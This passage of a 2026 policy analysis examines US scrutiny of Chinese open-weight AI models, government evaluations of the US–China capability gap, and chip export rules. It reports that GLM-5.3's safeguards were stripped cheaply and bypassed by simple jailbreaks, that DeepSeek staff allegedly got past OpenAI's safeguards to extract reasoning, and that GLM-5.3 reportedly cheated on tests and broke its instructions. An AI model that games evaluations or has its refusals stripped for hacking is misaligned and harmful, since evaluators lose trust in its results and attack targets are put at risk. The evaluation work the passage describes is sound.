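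The NSA had earlier considered warning businesses about using Chinese models, but the three immediate actions in the September advisory are for American AI developers. The advisory recommends that they look for signs such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. It also recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers, which could harm customers who are flagged by mistake and don't know it.

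The advisory is evidence about Alibaba's conduct, but it gives a company deciding whether to use Qwen little information about the model's security. Kratsios's point about guardrails is plausible, because a developer can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals, but checking it requires testing the finished model.

### The House committees and three companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the most public pressure on individual companies. They opened a joint investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. In July they wrote to DoorDash, citing a post on X in which the company's co-founder described how it used Chinese AI. Executives at other companies may have concluded that it was safer not to discuss their choice of model in public.

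The committees had formed a view before they saw the companies' records. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) opens the inquiry by charging that the two companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the lawmakers' actions politically driven and warned that they would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but the committees also found that companies choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap.

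The committees' report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November. Its strongest evidence is the company records, since Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all supplied documents and briefed staff. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

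Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' five findings and some of the support for each.

| Finding | Evidence the committees cite |
|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open models widely, and much of this use is hard to track | Chinese models' 41 per cent share of a year's downloads from the leading open-model site; the company records |
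| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption | An independent ranking in which the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
| Much of China's apparent progress depends on American models and data | The September advisory; a press report on sales of training data |
| Beijing uses open models to make other countries dependent | Chinese policy documents, state funding, low prices and new licence terms |
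| The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss some of them | Research on insecure code; findings on the hacking abilities of Zhipu's newest model |

The first finding is well supported on tracking. Anysphere's customers could not easily tell they were using a Chinese model, and a company that downloads weights for free leaves no payment for investigators to find. How widely companies use the models is less certain. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, and $5,000 is a small sum for a business of DoorDash's size. Download counts are also an imperfect measure, because a model downloaded once may serve millions of customers or none.

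The evidence for dependence is weaker, and DoorDash's answers count against the comparison with Huawei in the chairmen's foreword. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. The committees also write that the "monetization phase has begun", because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded even if the developer charges for the next version, so its main risk is falling behind competitors who upgrade.

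The chairmen have better evidence of Beijing's intentions. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described pairing cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements suggest that Beijing intends to create dependence, but DoorDash's answers suggest that the company had not become very dependent.

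On distillation, the committees rely on the September advisory, which has problems with its dates. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs, though they present the figure as unconfirmed. If the figure is right, Chinese developers pay for a good deal of their American material, which is hard to reconcile with the foreword's phrase "stolen intelligence".

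The committees also looked at Chinese military procurement. A July tender for a cyber training centre required the use of DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees noted that major American companies used some of the same model families. The overlap is a weak argument against those companies, because anyone, including an army, can download open weights. It would be more worrying if the military had helped to train the models.

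The research on insecure code is more relevant to buyers. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary coding benchmark would probably miss this because its tasks seldom mention such subjects. The finding therefore supports the committees' warning about the limits of evaluations, and it matters more for a coding tool such as Cursor than for Airbnb's support assistant. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' information to China.

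### What the committees took from NIST

The chairmen cite NIST for the claim that Zhipu's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They report NIST's conclusion accurately. CAISI published its assessment of the model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) quotes the assessment's conclusion in nearly the same words as the chairmen.

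The foreword also makes a more alarming claim. The chairmen write that "an American frontier AI developer" found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which they describe as having been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Their description matches an article by Fasano and colleagues, published through Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview. The chairmen report the finding accurately but do not name the company, so readers cannot tell that it sells competing models. They also omit the article's remark that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

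Bot Mutiny's summary attributes the exploit finding to both NIST and the developer. The foreword separates the two sources, which matters because the best open model at hacking may still not match Mythos Preview.

The chairmen go further than their sources when they conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their own example is a delay of five months, only slightly less than six. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by about six to seven months. Five months may well be too short to be safe, but that doesn't mean the gap has closed.

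The model's safeguards do little to limit the danger. The committees estimate that about $4,400 of work cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Many attackers would not need to spend that much, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

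The findings on hacking are good evidence that criminals now have a powerful free hacking tool, but they are much less useful for deciding whether Airbnb should use Qwen. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, attackers could still download GLM-5.3, and Alibaba would lose no revenue because Airbnb doesn't pay for the model. The findings are a stronger argument for fixing software faster and sharing information about attacks, which the committees also recommend.

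### The committees' recommendations

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product. They would also ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban could apply to private banks and power companies that sell nothing to the government, but Airbnb could presumably keep using its assistant.

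The American programme would most directly address the reason companies gave for using Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the chairmen examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies would "as always" ignore security to lower initial costs. If he is right, a cheap American model would change companies' choices much more than warnings alone.

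The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. CAISI had done this for about a year but had stopped publishing results by the month of the report. The proposed bans could take effect without new evaluations because they cover Chinese models as a group, with a narrow waiver process for federal use.

### A proposal to make companies disclose

Developers kept using Chinese models despite months of warnings. In October 2026, the three most popular models on OpenRouter by tokens were all Chinese. On 20 November, the day the committees published their report, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use such models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or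 Beijing. According to AsiaOne, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It said it used only a limited number of Chinese models, all open and run by approved US-based providers that kept its data separate and protected. This is compatible with the committees' findings. But a few models can handle many requests, as the 80,000 daily exchanges suggest, and Airbnb did not say what share of its customer service the Chinese models handled.

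The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances", and that it would protect the rights of Chinese businesses. Its quoted reply did not address the security of the models.

A disclosure rule would face some of the same problems as the procurement bills. Officials would have to decide whether it covered a model that a company had heavily modified. Thomson Reuters, for example, said it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. Officials would also have to decide whether a company whose programmers write code with Cursor counts as using Chinese AI.

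Customers could easily misread such a notice, because "we use a Chinese model" would describe both a service that sends conversations to Hangzhou and one that keeps them on a server in Virginia. A notice that gave the model's exact version and host would be more useful, since customers could look up whether anyone had tested it, but it would do little to shame companies whose models had done well.

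Moolenaar welcomed the proposal, calling disclosure an important step in managing the potential risks. He noted that some risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. CAISI's results support this for DeepSeek, whose political slant and vulnerability to hijacking both come with the weights. The results are less relevant to Airbnb's use of Qwen, because CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai but not Alibaba, and resistance to hijacking varied a great deal among those tested. Airbnb and Thomson Reuters have also modified their versions of Qwen, so those versions would need to be tested, not just Alibaba's original.

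## How test results become claims about the US–China capability gap

The House chairmen described the American lead as a length of time when they wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind". Testers can also state the lead as a difference in score, and the same result can look alarming on one measure but reassuring on the other.

### Points and months

The difference between two models' scores depends heavily on the test, because models that both score 95 per cent on an easy exam may get very different scores on a hard one.

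To calculate the delay, the tester finds the earliest American model that did about as well as the Chinese one and counts the months between the two releases. The tester therefore needs scores for older American models on the same tests.

CAISI combines its tests into one scale with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

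p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

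CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The best American models had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. If American models start improving faster, a Chinese developer can stay eight months behind while the gap in points grows.

CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 is 28 points either way, or about half a month at that pace. This margin covers only the statistical noise in the results, and choosing different tests can change the estimate by much more.

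### Two months behind or eight

NIST published the scores from CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking and called the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI did not convert the results into a gap in months.

Kimi K2's lag behind US models varied by subject. It fixed 56.2 per cent of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, while Anthropic's Opus 4, then more than five months old, fixed 66.7 per cent. But on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, Kimi K2 showed no lag, scoring 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. The contest has 58 problems, so that difference amounts to less than one problem.

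NIST's wording is also confusing. It called Kimi K2 "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Yet Kimi K2's largest gains were in those two fields, with almost 14 points on CVE-Bench and nearly seven on each mathematics contest. The two models scored the same on Cybench, the other hacking test.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published in May 2026, did give a delay. The scores behind it vary just as much.

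| Benchmark (per cent) | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
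| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks but beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. DeepSeek reported that, on benchmarks it chose itself, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 was therefore about two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and eight months behind on CAISI's, and these estimates could differ even if both sides reported their scores accurately.

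CAISI's figure deserves more trust, because CAISI committed itself to its list of benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to show. Two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, also use questions that are not public. That might suggest that DeepSeek had tuned its model for well-known tests. But the model did badly on the public hacking puzzles too, so it may simply be weaker at these kinds of work. (CAISI estimated that hacking score from a subset of the puzzles.)

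The eight-month gap also depends on CAISI's decision to give five fields equal weight: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the table, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. An agency that wanted a model for mathematical work could reasonably calculate a much shorter gap from the same scores.

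The mathematics contests are also saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to 100 per cent that the results barely distinguish them. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later, it scored 97.8 per cent on SMT 2025, ahead of the 95.0 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that was far better at coding and hacking. CAISI had used a prompt from Z.ai for formatting answers. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a bigger difference than that between any two models on any of the three contests. A saturated test makes the gap in points look small, and it cannot give a meaningful estimate of how far the Chinese model lags in time, because several generations of American models tie with it.

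### Eight months in May, six in July

DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind in CAISI's May evaluation, and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in July. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese developers gained two months on their American competitors.

But CAISI had changed its tests. Its July results omit ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4's worst benchmarks, and add ExploitBench, a hacking test. On the seven non-hacking benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 came out about two months later, so if the two were equally capable, its lag behind US models should have been two months longer. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, scoring 39.3 per cent on the hacking puzzles against DeepSeek V4's 32, and this must have raised its overall rating. Still, the change of tests probably explains part of the apparent gain.

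UK AISI has better evidence that the gap narrowed, at least in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses 70 short tasks, chosen from a larger set so that new models could be compared with old ones. The tasks range from problems for people with little security experience to ones that usually require an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months in internal tests.

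The institute also ran both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best American models at hacking. The institute considers these results weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such simulations.

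Readers can also infer different delays from the same results. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, placed DeepSeek V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the 70 tasks. That would mean a delay of five to eight months, whereas UK AISI reported five.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 in June and found it on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws in software. But in CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent. A model could well be good at the first two tasks and much worse at the third.

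Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions Z.ai could not have seen.

### Test budgets and unreleased models

Evaluators limit how much work a model may do on each task. CAISI allows one million tokens, weighted by type, for each hacking puzzle and 300 messages for each ExploitBench task. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network. A model that would have succeeded with a slightly higher limit counts as failing, so a tight limit favours efficient models. CAISI thinks its token limits are one likely reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

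Comparisons at equal token limits also don't account for large differences in price. UK AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on the simulated network at about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are useless if the model can never get past a certain step, but valuable if it succeeds once in every thirty tries. A gap measured per attempt can therefore overstate the American advantage for anyone on a budget.

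The size of the gap also depends on which American models are included. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, the highest of any American model and 36 points above GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5, the best American model on general release, was 19 points above GLM-5.2. CAISI's chart in May compared only publicly released models, whereas its July results included Mythos Preview.

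Adding a stronger American model to the comparison widens the gap in points but usually leaves the delay unchanged, since the delay depends on which older American model the Chinese one matches. If American companies finish models months before releasing them, counting from the release date makes the American lead look too short. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, which would make the lead look too long.

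A single model name can also cover versions with different capabilities. UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before. The institute noted that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of the frontier.

Testing American models with their outer safeguards off makes sense for comparing what the two countries' developers can build. But the gap is smaller for a criminal choosing between a guarded American model and an unguarded Chinese one, and the criminal may find the Chinese model more useful for some tasks.

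### The assessment of Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model performed "significantly below" the most recent American models at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

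ExploitBench gives partial credit on its 41 tasks. In each one, the model gets a version of V8 (the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser) with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 16 possible achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available achievements that a model reaches. Kimi K3's score is equivalent to about five achievements per task, and the American average to about twelve.

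Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the top level, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Zero out of 41 does not prove that Kimi K3 can't do it. Suppose each task is one independent trial with the same chance of success, *p*. The chance of failing all 41 is (1 − p)⁴¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

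p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07.

If Kimi K3's true success rate were 7 per cent, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing every task. Its failure on every task therefore rules out rates above about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. Even at a lower rate, an attacker with a hundred similar flaws might take over several targets. The American rate was about 49 per cent, so the gap is real. The calculation is only a rough guide because the tasks differ in difficulty and all concern one piece of software.

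The size of the gap in points also depends on the date. On 8 July, CAISI reported 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 per cent for the best American model it listed. Fifteen days later, GLM-5.2 had 24.4 per cent and the American average was 76.2 per cent. The gap grew from 36 points to 52, mainly because the institutes were now comparing GLM-5.2 with stronger American models. GLM-5.2's score also rose by three points, which the institutes did not explain. That rise is sizeable because Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by less than eight points.

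In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and averaged about step 15 in the other nine. The two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times out of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even at a rate of 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real company networks should be harder to attack, because this one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

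The institutes did not say how many months Kimi K3 was behind American models, but their other results allow an estimate. On CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6, which was released in February, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 scored lower on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, which was released in April. An American model of equal ability should therefore date from between February and April, which would put Kimi K3 three to five months behind.

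The simulated network test measures the gap less precisely. GLM-5.2 had got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Kimi K3 got six steps further, so Kimi K3 was less than eight months behind. GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 was probably more than three months behind. Opus 4.6 is the most likely match, because it had continued past step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. The claim that Kimi K3 equals a six-month-old American model on this test would be about right, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish a five-month gap from a seven-month one.

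"Significantly below" is thus accurate, but it is also consistent with a lag of less than half a year. American models had improved so quickly since February that a lag of a few months produced a gap of more than 40 points. Shen wrote that the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. That is true if the worry is that Chinese models have caught up, but the results are much less reassuring for a company that needs six months to fix its software, because Chinese models could reach the current American level before it finishes.

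The assessment is also limited evidence about the wider American lead, because the institutes tested only hacking and called the assessment preliminary. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in 2025 that American AI "dominates", but the assessment does not show whether that held against Kimi K3 in science, mathematics or ordinary programming. UK AISI planned to run its 70 short tasks once the weights were out. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

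### GLM-5.3 and the six-month lead

Three weeks after the assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored well ahead of Kimi K3 in the company's own tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's. On CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent.

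These were the developer's scores, but a government tester, Japan's AI Safety Institute, has since supported one of them. The institute's own evaluation, published on 30 October, also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

High scores also call for caution. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model completed multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions. A correct answer reached by cheating is weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. To detect cheating, testers have to read the records of what the model did, and a table of scores does not show whether they have.

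The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee argued that a six-month lead no longer holds in hacking, citing CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That finding cannot support the argument by itself because it only ranks GLM-5.3 against other open models, and the best open model could be two months or two years behind the closed American models. The committees' relevant evidence is Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Mythos Preview.

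That comparison implies a delay shorter than the five months the committees mention. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the delay was about four months, or nearly five if measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, the best American model of April, scoring 54.4 per cent against the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. GLM-5.3 was still more than 20 points below the average of the leading American models in July.

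Barry's longer estimate, six to seven months, comes from an index of hacking ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. On that index, GLM-5.3 scores about as high as the best closed models did at the start of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that its weaker predecessor, GLM-5.2, had already matched February's Opus 4.6. The two organisations use different tests, and one benchmark on which GLM-5.3 did unusually well or badly could account for a difference of two months.

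The published estimates for 2026 cover a wide range, even for a single model.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese model | Tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
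| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The committees were therefore right that some good estimates for hacking are below six months. CAISI and UK AISI had both published figures of about four months in July, well before GLM-5.3. But other estimates, including the most recent, are above six months. There is also much less evidence for abilities other than hacking. CAISI's only overall estimates for 2026 are eight months for DeepSeek V4 and six for GLM-5.2, and it used different tests for each. UK AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

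That warning has become more important since developers began deciding how good at hacking their models should be. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 for its security skills and said that field trials with Chinese universities and security firms had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Moonshot took the opposite approach in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it described as its most capable open model of that size. Kimi K3.1 Pro could easily score further behind American models on a hacking test than Kimi K3 did, even if it is better at everything else.

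## How evaluation findings are used in arguments over chip exports

The United States restricts chip sales to hold back Chinese AI, so legislators and researchers have used estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones to judge whether the restrictions work. They have reached opposite conclusions. The officials who write the chip rules have apparently not cited any model evaluations.

### The chip rules in December 2026

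Nvidia responded to the October 2022 restrictions by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, such as the H800 and later the H20. On 15 April 2025 the Commerce Department banned sales of the H20 to China as well, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

Nine months later the department relaxed its policy on a more powerful chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The policy also covers weaker chips, which would include the H20. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and may send China and Macau no more than half as many of the chips as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must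 test chips from every shipment to confirm that they perform as described, but the rule doesn't require tests of any AI model.

Chinese companies could also use data centres in countries such as Malaysia to rent chips they could not buy. In June 2026 Moolenaar and Gottheimer backed a bill to make American cloud companies check their customers' identities, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department went further with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

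The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating of computing speed. The January policy covers chips rated up to 21,000, so the threshold equals about 570 of the fastest chips it covers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for some American-owned buyers.

| What a Chinese company wants | Position in December 2026 |
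|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest AI chips, in China | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| H200s or weaker controlled chips, in China | Licence needed; officials decide case by case |
| Controlled chips for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed; officials presume refusal |
| To rent large amounts of computing abroad | The chips' supplier needs a licence; existing services have until mid-February 2027 to get one |

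Morrison Foerster does not list the January policy among the November rule's changes, so it presumably still applies. Together, the policy and the rule oddly give a Chinese company a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one it owns in Malaysia.

### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

On 16 April 2025, the day after the H20 ban, the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which treated DeepSeek's success as a reason for tighter chip controls. It opens with an unnamed American AI executive, who said that the lead was "closer to three months" than the 18 months the industry talked about. The committee gave no test results to support either number.

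The committee's main evidence on chips was an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. That description includes chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. The H20s, half of the total, had been restricted for one day when the committee wrote this. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 limits, and DeepSeek's parent company probably bought its A100s before those limits existed. Only the 10,000 H100s would be hard to explain without smuggling or some other way around the rules.

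The committee also suspected smuggling through Singapore. Nvidia attributed a large share of its sales to customers there, but the chips it shipped to the country accounted for less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Chinese buyers may have been using Singaporean companies to hide their purchases, or firms may only have placed orders from offices in Singapore for data centres elsewhere. Better evidence comes from a criminal case in which Singaporean authorities charged three people. The committee wrote that the charges concerned illegal exports to DeepSeek. A year later, it described what appears to be the same case but said only that the servers had gone to China.

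The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models in breach of their owners' terms. It relied on meetings with industry leaders and a written statement from OpenAI. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and the committee did not publish the account records. The resemblance proves little by itself, because a model could also pick up OpenAI's phrasing from training on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online.

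The claims about data were the least certain. The committee says in its summary that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, but it later concedes that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed".

The press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped several of these qualifications. The report's figure of 85 per cent for altered or suppressed answers came from outside reporting and covered only politically sensitive topics. The press release said that DeepSeek altered or suppressed more than 85 per cent of its responses, without limiting the claim to those topics. The report called distillation "highly likely", but the press release stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material.

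The committee asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the chip rules, and for controls on the H20, which Commerce had just imposed. It also wanted limits on remote access, closer scrutiny of exports to Singapore, technology in the chips to verify their location, and a ban on government purchases of Chinese models. The January 2026 policy loosened chip controls instead, but the November 2026 rule, nineteen months after the committee's request, covered remote access and Singapore.

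The committee recommended that BIS describe sensitive AI models by what they can do, such as help to create weapons, as well as by the amount of computation used to train them. This definition would have been hard to apply without testing models, so it would have given model tests a formal place in export controls. The department has since moved away from the computation-based approach without adopting the committee's proposal. The November rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

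The Commerce Department has used export controls on particular American models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. A similar directive would do little about a Chinese open-weight model, because anyone can already download it.

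### Chip decisions without CAISI

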